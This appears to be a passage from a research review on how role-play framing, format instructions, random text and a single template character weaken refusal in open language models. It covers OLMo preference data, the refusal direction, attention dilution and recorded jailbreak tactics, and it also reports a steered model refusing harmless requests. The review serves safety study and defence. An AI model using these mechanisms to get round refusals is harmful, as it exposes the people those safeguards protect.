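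Xiao and Aranguri tested their repairs only on OLMo 2, but when the Allen Institute released OLMo 3, they applied the clustering to its 7B model and found a different failure. Harmful requests presented as role-play, a framing distractor, produced harmful replies 39.3% of the time before DPO and 70.0% after it. The SFT checkpoint was already weak here, unlike OLMo 2's. Xiao and Aranguri took the test prompts from a cluster that had shown this change, so the increase would probably be smaller on a fresh sample. They also did not test the same requests without the role-play, so the figures measure the effect of DPO but not that of the role-play.

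A follow-up study, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), traced some of this to the same kind of mistake in the data. It examined Dolci, the preference dataset for OLMo 3, and found examples that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, refusal of harmful requests fell after DPO. Goodfire's summary of the study, *Predictive Data Debugging*, adds that the largest model used the Tülu 3 data instead of Dolci, and that in the pairs responsible, a fictional setting often served as the justification for complying. Preference data can thus weaken refusal of requests with framing distractors as well as formatting distractors. The two studies are not independent of each other, because Aranguri took part in both. Aranguri also works for Goodfire, which sells tools for this kind of analysis. However, the Allen Institute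 accepts the finding and describes the increased compliance as a safety regression in its own model in *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* (Ai2, 2026).

Bhalla and colleagues compared removing data with a repair called reward shaping, which leaves the pairs in place but changes the reward that training is meant to increase:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × s(x, y)

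Here r is the original reward for reply y to prompt x, s measures how strongly the reply shows an unwanted trait, and λ sets the size of the correction. If the accepted reply was preferred partly because it complied with a harmful request, the correction removes that part of its advantage. A larger λ can strengthen refusal beyond its level before DPO, which removing data cannot easily do. Of the repairs tested, this one most consistently increased refusal of harmful requests without increasing refusal of harmless ones, and it kept much of the general improvement from DPO.

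Refusal may be unusually easy to repair in this way. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to trace seven behaviors in OLMo 3 to its SFT data, using several methods, including a variant of Xiao and Aranguri's. They trained a low-compute version of the model on about 25,000 examples, removed the 10% or 25% ranked highest for each behavior, and retrained. For most behaviors, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Refusal was the main exception. When they trained only on coding problems, most of the other behaviors still appeared but refusal did not, so the model seems to learn refusal from specific examples.

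Rosser and Lee also ran a test in which they knew which examples were harmful. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model behave badly on unrelated questions too, with 6,000 harmless ones. The model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing half of the examples lowered this to 13.9% when they were chosen at random, 6.1% when they were chosen with the activation method, and 0% when they were chosen by a language model that read and scored each one. The activation method found relevant data, but a language-model judge may be more reliable when the bad examples can be recognized by reading them.

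## Experiments that add text unrelated to the request

Unlike a word limit, a page about lighthouses gives the model no instruction to follow, so if it weakens refusal, the cause must be something else, such as the prompt's length or unfamiliar form. There is little evidence that random distractors weaken refusal by themselves. In the main safety test, two open-weight models showed no clear change in refusal, and one closed model refused clearly more often.

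### Random text around disguised requests

Lee and colleagues describe this test in an appendix to *Lost in the Noise*. They rewrote harmful requests from StrongREJECT and HarmBench using two established jailbreak methods: PAIR, in which an attacking language model repeatedly revises a prompt, and PAP, which rephrases a request persuasively. They then gave the models the rewritten requests alone, with random documents, or with random chat history.

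In the rest of the benchmark, each question came after 100 documents or 20 real chatbot conversations, and most distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens. If the safety test used the same material, each request was a small part of the prompt and came at the end. The table gives the average refusal rates for the two sets of requests.

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat history |
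|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.3% | 75.9% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 38.7% | 37.6% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1% | 49.0% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.0% | 43.0% | 57.5% |

The first two models are open-weight and the Gemini models are closed. The 43.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash appears to be an error, because the two rates it is based on, 45.4% and 39.0%, average 42.0%, which would mean no change.

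The paper reports percentage changes relative to the starting rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 49.0%, an increase of 10.9 percentage points, which the paper gives as 28.6%. The same 10.9-point increase in gpt-oss-120b would appear as 13%, because that model started from a much higher rate.

Every prompt in the test already contains a jailbreak, so the test can show whether random text helps or hinders that jailbreak, but not whether random text alone would get a model to answer a request it normally refuses. A lower refusal rate would also not necessarily mean more harmful help, since a model might discuss the documents instead.

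### How much of the change could be chance

Lee and colleagues do not give the number of prompts behind each rate, but the rates suggest it was about 100. Of the 24 rates (four models, three conditions, two sets of requests), 17 are whole percentages, as one would expect with 100 prompts. The other seven all match a whole number of refusals out of 97, 98 or 99, probably because a few prompts failed to produce a usable reply. For example, 85.9% is 85 out of 99, and 43.9% is 43 out of 98.

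With 100 prompts and a refusal rate p near 50%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / 100 ) = 1.96 × √( 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 ) ≈ 0.098

or about 10 points either way. An average over both sets of requests has about 200 prompts behind it, which reduces the margin to about 7 points. But a change is the difference between two such averages, and both are uncertain, so its margin is back to about 10 points (8 for gpt-oss-120b, whose rates are further from 50%).

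By this measure, the drop of 6.4 points in gpt-oss-120b could easily be chance, as could both changes in DeepSeek-R1. With chat history added, gpt-oss-120b rose from 79.0% to 83.0% on StrongREJECT but fell from 85.9% to 77.0% on HarmBench. The rise of 10.9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro is just outside the margin, but it is one of eight comparisons in the table. If there were no real effects and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one falling outside the margin would be about one in three. Only the rise of 15.5 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash is too large to dismiss as chance.

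These margins treat each condition as a separate sample. A request-by-request comparison, which the paper lacks, might show that the drop in gpt-oss-120b is real.

### Why refusals might rise

To check for over-refusal, Lee and colleagues also gave the models harmless questions from XSTest. With distractors, refusals of these questions fell or hardly changed. They conclude that the models had become better at detecting jailbreaks. They suggest, but did not test, that random text amplifies subtle signs of a jailbreak.

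The check rules out a general rise in refusal, but it used ordinary questions, while the harmful requests had been rewritten by PAIR or PAP. Harmless requests in the same persuasive style would have shown whether the models were detecting harm or just reacting to the style.

A simpler possible explanation is that thousands of tokens of other text spoil the prompt wording that PAIR tunes to get past refusal. Running PAIR with the random documents already in place would test this. If the attack recovered its strength, the documents had only disrupted it, but if it stayed weak, it would be more plausible that the documents expose jailbreaks.

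The chat history came from real conversations, so it might also have contained harmful requests or refusals. An earlier refusal in the prompt could well make another more likely. Lee and colleagues removed harmful material from the training data they built, but for the test distractors they describe only checking that the text did not contain the question or information relevant to it.

### The large drops on the bias test

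In the main text, Lee and colleagues make the much stronger claim that random distractors alone are enough to bypass guardrails and cause misalignment. Their evidence comes from BBQ, a test of social bias. One of its questions mentions a lawyer and a bartender and asks who did very well in high school. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks the lawyer is relying on a stereotype. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported score on BBQ fell from 94.0% to 60.5%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 93.0% to 33.7%.

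In the paper's results table, the two low scores are in the rows for "hard negative" distractors, not random text. Hard negatives are misleading text that a language model wrote to resemble the question. Unrelated text also lowered scores, but by far less than the paper claims. With random documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.0% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.0%. With random chat history, they scored 84.0% and 85.0%, respectively.

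The claim has more support in small open-weight models. Random documents lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 73.0% to 52.6%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking apparently fell from 82.0% to 54.0%, but that drop is doubtful because a second table lists what seems to be the same model at 91.0% with random documents. But guessing when the right answer is "cannot answer" is a different failure from complying with a harmful request.

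### A single meaningless character

Even one added character can change whether older open models refuse a request. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, added a meaningless character to the chat template, the fixed text that a program wraps around a user's message before passing it to the model. They discovered the effect through an error in another experiment.

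The experiment covered 14 open models and 100 requests from AdvBench. Adding a character raised the rate of harmful replies from 3% to 100% for Vicuna-7B, from 21% to 58% for Mistral-7B and from 0% to 37% for Qwen2-72B. Both sizes of Llama 2 stayed at 0%, and Llama 3 8B reached only 3%. Replies were classified using a list of refusal phrases, which gave the right result for 74 of 80 hand-checked replies. That error rate is far too small to explain a rise of 97 points. Mistral-7B's mathematics score fell only slightly when the character was added, so the character did not simply make the model less capable.

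Lin and colleagues trace the effect to pretraining data. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through the models' tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and checked what followed the character when it formed its own token. With most of the tokenizers, a number followed at least 96% of the time. When the character comes at the start of a model's reply, the model may therefore begin a numbered list, which is unlikely to turn into a refusal. This fits the evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

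The replies partly support the explanation. No model began a reply with a number until the character was added, after which Guanaco, Mistral and Vicuna did so in 82% to 98% of replies. But the first Llama model never did, and its rate of harmful replies still rose from 1% to 92%, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 ordinary examples, but for one copy they put the character in front of each example. That copy gave harmful replies 23% of the time, compared with 99% for the other. Other punctuation could still jailbreak it. They suggest that something similar in Llama 2's fine-tuning protected that model.

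Adding the character requires editing the template, which someone who can only type messages into an app cannot do, so it is not a random distractor in the usual sense. Lin and colleagues present it as a way to study models, not as a practical attack. Still, it shows that a prompt can weaken refusal without being long, disguising anything or containing an instruction. Departing from the format used in safety training was enough, as mismatched generalization would predict.

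### Length, position, relevance and instructions

Adding a random document to a prompt makes the prompt longer, moves the request away from its usual place and surrounds it with another topic. If the added text contains instructions, as in the "distractors" attack that Wei and colleagues tried in 2023, the model also has other tasks to carry out. To find which of these changes causes a jailbreak, an experiment has to vary one and hold the others constant.

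*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how the length of added text affects refusals. The study used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models that can operate tools, and added up to 200,000 randomly chosen tokens after the task. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only to half its original level according to the results section. The refusal rate of the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 changed less, falling slightly with up to 50,000 tokens and rising as the prompt approached the model's maximum input length.

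Much of this may have little to do with safety. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless versions of the tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some refusals. Grok 4 Fast refused less, but it also became unable to do the harmless tasks, and its score on them fell to zero.

Two other studies link longer contexts to weaker safety in open models, but neither isolates the effect of unrelated text. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) conclude from tests of Llama and Qwen models that context length matters most and that even meaningless text can weaken safety. However, their prompts with meaningless text also contained a jailbreak instruction. In *LongSafety* (2025), Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the context grew, while for other models the relevance of the text seemed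 to matter more. The shortest contexts in that comparison kept the passages most relevant to the request, so length and relevance changed together.

Studies have tested the effects of a distractor's position, relevance and instruction content more clearly, but they mostly measured task performance rather than refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues found that text placed after the task did more damage than text placed before it. For GPT-4.1-nano, unrelated stories did the least damage, followed by related encyclopedia articles, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks, which did the most. That order suggests that competing instructions distract a model more than irrelevant prose does. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as distractors became more similar to the question. When they mixed several kinds of distractor and kept the total length constant, the mixture did more damage than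 any one kind, so length alone cannot explain the effect.

*LongGuard* (2026), a study of guard models, has the best design for separating the causes. It places the same short text at five positions in contexts of 256 to 32,768 words. Each context has one version filled with random passages and another filled with related ones, all drawn from a pool built to be free of safety risks. Adding filler both lengthens the prompt and reduces the harmful share of it, so *LongGuard* includes a control in which contexts of the same length consist entirely of copies of the harmful text. If a guard fails on the filler contexts but not on the copies, the cause is dilution rather than length.

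The table shows what each experiment measured when it varied one factor.

| Factor | Experiment | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Length, together with dilution | Hadeliya and colleagues | Refusals and task scores |
| Length without dilution | *LongGuard* | Verdicts of guard models |
| Position | Hadeliya and colleagues, Lee and colleagues | Task scores |
| Position | *LongGuard* | Verdicts of guard models |
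| Relevance | Hadeliya and colleagues, Lee and colleagues | Task scores |
| Relevance | *LongGuard* | Verdicts of guard models |
| Instruction content | Hadeliya and colleagues | Task scores |

The same design would work for studying refusal in chat models. Researchers could place plain harmful requests and matched harmless ones in neutral text of a fixed length, then add a single harmless instruction to half of the prompts. Instruction content seems the most promising factor to test, because OLMo 2 complied with some harmful requests accompanied only by a short formatting distractor. Long text might instead work by drawing the model's attention away from the request, in which case the extra instruction would make little difference.

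## Measurements of refusal inside the model

If long text weakens refusal by drawing attention away from the request, researchers should be able to measure this inside an open-weight model. They can record the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, and look for a signal that tends to fall when the model complies. This gives correlational evidence. To get causal evidence, they can change the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes.

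### Activations and attention

A language model updates each token's activation layer by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, an activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens, and another component processes each token separately and adds its output. The activation of the last token in the prompt matters most for refusal, because the model uses it to compute the first token of its reply. This token usually belongs to the chat template, which adds a few tokens after the user's message.

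Attention happens in many parallel units called heads. A head gives each token i a score sᵢ, then converts the scores into weights:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

An attention head passes on a weighted average of what the tokens contribute. Since the weights add up to 1, added text reduces the weight on the request if the original tokens' scores stay the same. The reduction may be tiny or very large, depending on the scores of the added tokens.

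### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They subtracted one average from the other:

refusal direction = average activation(harmful requests) − average activation(harmless requests)

This gave a separate direction for each layer and each template token after the request. The direction that controlled refusal best on a further set of requests was kept, and the process was repeated for 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

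They then ran two causal tests. Removing the direction from the activations made the models answer many harmful requests that they otherwise refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The prompts stayed the same, so the changes in behavior must have come from the changes in the activations.

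A single direction does not fully explain refusal. After a weight edit equivalent to removing that direction, Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), but to only 22.6% with it, so the edited model could still refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several directions that raised refusal rates by similar amounts but produced different styles of refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

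The refusal component measures how strongly a prompt activates the direction. If h is the activation of the last token and r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the component is their dot product:

refusal component = h · r

Some studies report the cosine similarity instead.

### A worked example of dilution

This illustration uses invented numbers, two-dimensional activations and a single attention head. Let r = (0.6, 0.8) be the refusal direction. Each token of a harmful request contributes (6, 8), and each token of some harmless added text contributes (4, −3). Suppose the model refuses when the refusal component exceeds 5.

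With a request of 20 tokens and nothing else, the weighted average is (6, 8), so the refusal component is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10 and the model refuses. Now add 60 harmless tokens with the same scores as the request. The request's share of the attention falls to 20/80, or 25%, and the activation becomes

0.25 × (6, 8) + 0.75 × (4, −3) = (4.5, −0.25)

The refusal component is now 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.8 × (−0.25) = 2.5, and the model complies. The added text contains no argument or instruction and has this effect only by taking up attention.

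Equal scores are the worst case for a head meant to detect harm. If training leads the head to score request tokens 3 points higher than the others, each request token gets about 20 times as much weight as each other token, because e³ is about 20. The request then gets 87% of the attention, and the refusal component is 8.7. With 12,000 harmless tokens, the same head would give the request only about 3%, but a score advantage of 6.4 would raise its share to half. Dilution therefore depends on how much higher the model's heads score the request, as well as on the length of the added text.

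### Attention to the request during an attack

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured how much attention four open-weight models paid to the harmful request in a prompt. They calculated an attention rate for every head in every layer by dividing the request's share of attention when the attack text is present by its share when the attack text is absent. A rate of 0.5 means that the request has lost half its share.

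In one experiment, an automated search optimized a 60-token suffix placed after each of 100 AdvBench requests. In Gemma 2 9B, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. The suffix length stayed the same, so most of the drop came from the suffix's content rather than its length. Hu and colleagues also took finished attacks of several types and replaced random parts of the added text with a meaningless placeholder. As they replaced more of the text, attention to the request rose and the attacks succeeded less often.

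This shows that attention and refusal change together, but changing a prompt's text also changes many other things in the model. The defence that Hu and colleagues built on the finding does not settle whether the change in attention causes the change in refusal, since they say the defence could also work by making the model miss the harmful request altogether. Their median covers all attention heads, most of which may have nothing to do with refusal.

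Arditi and colleagues studied more relevant heads in a smaller experiment on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They gave the model 128 harmful requests, each in three versions: plain, with an optimized suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The optimized suffix reduced the refusal signal to about its level on harmless requests. It also made the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction shift their attention from the request to the suffix. The refusal signal stayed high with the random suffix.

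Of these measurements, that one comes closest to testing a random distractor, and it counts against the idea that any added text dilutes refusal. But it covers only one small model, and a suffix is far shorter than 100 documents. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined much longer text and found that the refusal component for harmful requests in Qwen3-14B fell as the model's own harmless reasoning grew from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens.

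### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model may have detected harm even when its refusal component is low. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues examined Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the template that follows it. Leaving out the template tokens had lowered Llama 3's refusal rate for harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, which suggested that much of the refusal signal forms at those tokens.

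When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were similar to those for harmful requests it refused. At the end of the template, they were closer to those for harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that activations at the end of the request mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the template mainly reflect whether the model will refuse.

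To test this causally, Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the request and a refusal direction from those at the end of the template. They then asked the model whether a request could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model describe harmful requests as harmless, but subtracting the refusal direction did not. These different effects suggest that the two directions represent different things.

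The harmfulness and refusal signals are still connected. When Zhao and colleagues gave Llama 3 harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time, compared with up to 100% for the refusal direction. A model normally refuses when it detects harm, but *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that GPT-OSS can detect harm and still be persuaded to comply. The ethical words in jailbroken reasoning would fit this pattern.

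Because the harm and refusal signals are separate, researchers can check whether a framing distractor disguises the purpose of a request. If it does, the harm signal should fall. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording sometimes lowered this signal so far that the model treated a harmful request as harmless. Attacks that used fixed templates or optimized suffixes mainly lowered the refusal signal, and in some cases the harm signal stayed high.

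Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found a similar split in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured both signals in a late layer for three kinds of successful jailbreak:

| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Stays high | Falls |
| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | Falls | Stays active |
| Disguising the request as code | Falls | Falls |

A persona is a framing distractor, but on this evidence it does not work by hiding the harm in a request, whereas PAIR seems to do so. The model complied with PAIR prompts while the refusal direction was active, so a high refusal signal in one layer evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal. This result also conflicts with a general claim in *HARC* that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction.

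With the persona and PAIR attacks, both signals were strong again during the first 32 tokens of the reply. Chua and colleagues think the signals return too late, because the model has already started to comply. All these jailbreak results are correlational, because neither study restored a single signal to see whether the model would then refuse.

Training can also weaken refusal while leaving the harm signal intact. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models then accepted new harmful requests, but their harm signal hardly changed. The mislabelled preference pairs in OLMo 2's training data could have had a similar effect.

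### The first token of the reasoning

In reasoning models, the refusal signal can fall at another point. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied three distilled DeepSeek models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the one Rowney and Ying tested. It paired each with an ordinary chat model from the same family and measured a refusal signal at each token, using the dot product averaged over all layers.

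While the models processed 100 harmful prompts, the reasoning models' refusal signal partly matched that of their partners. At the first token of the reply, the reasoning models' signal dropped while their partners' stayed strong. Yang and colleagues measured how much the gap between the two models in each pair widened at this point, as a percentage of the average size of the signals involved. The increase was 189% for the 8B Llama-based model, 100% for the 14B Qwen model and 20% for the 7B Qwen model.

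They then intervened at that first token in two of the models. In one test they forced the reasoning to begin with a safety-related word, and in another they added the refusal direction to the activations at that token only. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies to StrongREJECT requests.

| Model | No intervention | Safety-related first word | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
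| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.2 | 20.1 | 15.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

These causal tests show that a small change at the start of the reasoning can prevent many harmful replies, but not that the drop in the signal explains why the models fail. The 7B model had by far the smallest widening but gave more harmful replies than the 8B model. It is also less closely matched to its partner, because DeepSeek built it from a mathematics model. In the 8B model, the signal fell at the first token even for harmless prompts. Both models usually began with a word such as "Okay", even when they went on to refuse. The drop may therefore be a normal part of starting to reason, which becomes dangerous only if the model does not return to refusing as it reasons.

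Yang and colleagues attribute it to a focus on carrying out the task. They used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each input token contributes to an output, to compare instruction words such as "write" with the harmful words in the same instruction. For prompts that led to harmful replies, the strongest instruction word contributed 3.50 times as much as the strongest harmful word in the reasoning models and 2.19 times as much in the ordinary models.

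This comparison is weaker than it looks because the calculation measured what made "Okay" more likely than "Sorry" in the reasoning models, but what made "Sorry" more likely than "Okay" in the ordinary models. Harmful words should contribute more to an apology. The ratio in the reasoning models was also almost as high, at 3.28, for prompts that they eventually refused.

### How an answer format can suppress refusal

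Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, provide better evidence that an instruction can compete with refusal. They used WMDP, a standard multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B each question twice, once with its answer options and once as an open question. The models refused some of the open questions but almost never the multiple-choice versions, even when they refused the open version most of the time.

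The refusal direction showed the same difference in Llama. For questions that the model usually refused in open form, the cosine similarity with the direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in that form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03. Epifantsev and colleagues tested the parts of the prompt separately and found that the instruction to answer with a letter, which is effectively a formatting distractor, was decisive wherever they placed it.

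In Llama, switching off the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing a letter lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised the probability of a token that typically opens a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. The heads that produce the requested format therefore seem to suppress refusal to some extent.

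The effect was small, and even weaker in Qwen3-8B. At a probability of 0.05, the model would still rarely refuse. The result also may not fully apply to a word limit, because the model must still write a harmful answer rather than just choose a letter.

### Comparing three explanations

Together with the earlier experiments, these measurements suggest three explanations for how a distractor might weaken refusal. The added text could dilute the refusal signal, disguise the request's purpose, or trigger a learned preference for following instructions that outweighs refusal. These explanations make different predictions for each kind of distractor.

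| Explanation | Framing distractor | Formatting distractor | Random distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diluted signal | Weakens refusal more if it is longer | Has little effect, because it is short | Weakens refusal most, because it is longest |
| Disguised purpose | Weakens refusal by lowering the harm signal | Has no effect | Has no effect |
| Preference for following instructions | Weakens refusal if it sets the model a task | Weakens refusal but not the harm signal | Has no effect unless it contains instructions |

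For formatting distractors, the best-supported explanation is a preference for following instructions, and some of the evidence is causal. Switching off the letter-choosing heads made refusal slightly more likely. Removing mislabelled preference pairs from OLMo 2's training data made harmful replies less common, although those pairs may have weakened refusal in general. The other two explanations fit poorly because a word limit doesn't hide anything and adds only a few tokens.

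No single explanation covers framing distractors. Persuasive rewording can lower the harm signal, as the disguise explanation predicts, while a persona can lower only the refusal signal. The evidence for both is correlational. A long framing distractor might also dilute the signal, and a distractor that sets a task might trigger the preference for following instructions, so several causes could act in the same prompt.

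With random distractors, the main safety test found no clear fall in refusal in two open-weight models, and one closed model refused more often, even though dilution should matter most for this kind of distractor. Dilution alone cannot produce such a rise. If the model would answer the request and would not refuse the random text on its own, both have refusal components below the threshold, and so does any weighted average of them. With the worked example's threshold of 5, suppose a jailbroken request has a component of 4 and random text has a component of 0. Any weighted average lies between 0 and 4, so the model still complies.

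A rise in refusals therefore needs another cause. The random text in that test may have disrupted the jailbreak wording by drawing attention mainly from the disguise, leaving the harmful part more prominent. This would still be dilution, but it would be uneven and weaken the attack instead of the refusal. Any refusals in the added chat history could also raise the refusal signal. Or the model might decline more often for reasons unrelated to harm. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found that as the context grew longer, models more often declined to answer questions with a false premise, which were not safety refusals.

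OLMo 2 would be a good model for testing the explanations against one another. Researchers could measure the harm signal, the refusal component and attention to the request in its checkpoints from before and after preference training, with and without a word limit. If preference training taught the model to prioritize following instructions, the word limit should lower only the refusal component, and only in the later checkpoint. Researchers could then reverse this drop to test whether it causes the harmful replies.

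## Recorded conversations and tests of released models

Researchers usually write their own distractors for experiments, so the results do not show how often real users add such text. Public records of chatbot conversations allow a rough estimate. Several organizations also test released models for refusal, which helps show whether distractors still matter for current open-weight models.

### Tactics in recorded chats

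*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) searched two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for the tactics people use to get harmful answers. Nobody had instructed these users to attack a model. Xiao and Aranguri later took their 120 test prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Jiang, Rao and colleagues began their search with single exchanges in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the reply as harmful. They gave these prompts to Tülu 2 7B, a model with light safety training, and kept the 16,854 that led to replies Llama Guard classified as harmful. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then reduced every prompt to its core request and listed the tactics around it, adding new ones where the 35 did not fit. It found 105,438 uses of a tactic, an average of 6.26 per prompt. Grouping similar definitions produced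 5,688 clusters.

Two of the common categories involve irrelevant text. "Irrelevant distractor components" are objects, descriptions or scenes that hide the request without changing it. "Irrelevant distractor instructions" are arbitrary instructions about unimportant aspects of the answer. The table gives their shares and those of some related categories. The matches in the last column are approximate.

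| Category | Share | Closest kind of distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious scenario | 15.5% | Framing |
| Irrelevant distractors | 7.0% | Framing or random |
| Style constraint | 2.6% | Formatting |
| Irrelevant instructions | 2.5% | Formatting |
| Templated output format | 2.4% | Formatting |

Fictitious scenarios were the most common tactic, and irrelevant distractors came fifth. Irrelevant distractors are hard to classify because they are unrelated to the request, like random distractors, but help to hide it, like framing distractors. Users also typed them as part of their own messages. None of the common categories resembles the 100 unrelated documents in *Lost in the Noise*, which stand in for material that a search tool might add.

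The paper's term for these figures, percentages "of occurrence", is ambiguous. If they are shares of all the tactics GPT-4 found, irrelevant distractors occurred about 7,400 times, or 0.44 times per prompt. If they are shares of prompts, only about 1,200 prompts contained one. Either way, distractors were not rare in prompts that led to harmful replies.

The counts may be too high, because the instructions told GPT-4 that each prompt was a jailbreak and asked it to list every strategy the prompt used. A request for lively dialogue in a story could then count as a tactic even if the user just wanted lively dialogue. That would be a labelling error if the aim is to study attackers, but for formatting distractors, such an innocent request fits Xiao and Aranguri's argument that people trigger the failure by accident.

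The counts also do not show that the distractors worked. Jiang, Rao and colleagues kept a prompt if Tülu 2 7B gave a harmful reply to the full prompt, and this filter did not check whether the model would have refused the core request alone. One of the 35 hand-defined categories is for unusual harmful requests made plainly, so some prompts evidently needed no disguise. GPT-4 had already extracted the core requests, so sending them to Tülu 2 7B would have provided the comparison.

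GPT-4 found only 1.77 to 2.07 tactics per prompt in samples from three public safety training datasets, about a third of the number in the recorded prompts. Models whose refusal training consists mainly of simple requests may not learn to refuse complicated ones, as mismatched generalization predicts.

Jiang, Rao and colleagues also built new attacks that each combined several of the tactics. The attacks eventually succeeded for 93% to 98% of 159 HarmBench requests on four open-weight models, with an average of two to three attempts. Because the tactics were combined, these rates do not measure the effect of a distractor alone.

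People who set out to break a model also rely mostly on framing. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* describes users who were not asked to break a model, but *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed a red-teaming challenge, in which participants deliberately tried to get past a model's safeguards. Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 dialogues (51.0%). Some participants succeeded by simply asking, and the study puts them in a separate category.

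### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Jiang, Rao and colleagues studied chats with models that are now old. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) introduced a safety index for current models. The index combines five evaluations: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and AA-Safety-Adversarial. The first four are public. Artificial Analysis built the fifth to test whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques, so it is the most relevant to distractors.

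The score combines a model's refusal rate on harmful requests with its compliance rate on harmless requests of the same type, and gives refusals more weight. This prevents a model that refuses everything from getting the top score, but very different models can still score the same. Suppose the score were a weighted average in which refusals counted for two-thirds. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 96% of harmless ones would score 92, and so would a model that refused 96% and answered 84%. To measure a distractor's effect, a researcher would need the refusal rate on harmful requests by itself, with and without the distractor.

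Artificial Analysis ran the open-weight models locally, without an outside safety classifier, and tested the closed models through their makers' services. It says this simulates how a motivated person could use each model. The method is sensible for comparing risk, but it does not compare the models' training on equal terms, because some of the closed models' refusals may come from filters on company servers. An open model on a website that uses a good guard model could do better than its index score suggests.

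For a truly motivated attacker, who can abliterate a local copy, the index probably makes open models look safer than they are.

### Requests from a would-be terrorist

Abliteration had a very large effect in a test by Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the group rated more than 130 models in 2026 on hundreds of requests that someone planning an attack might make. Three in five models failed. Open-weight and closed models scored about the same, but every abliterated model failed. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 before abliteration and about 3 afterwards.

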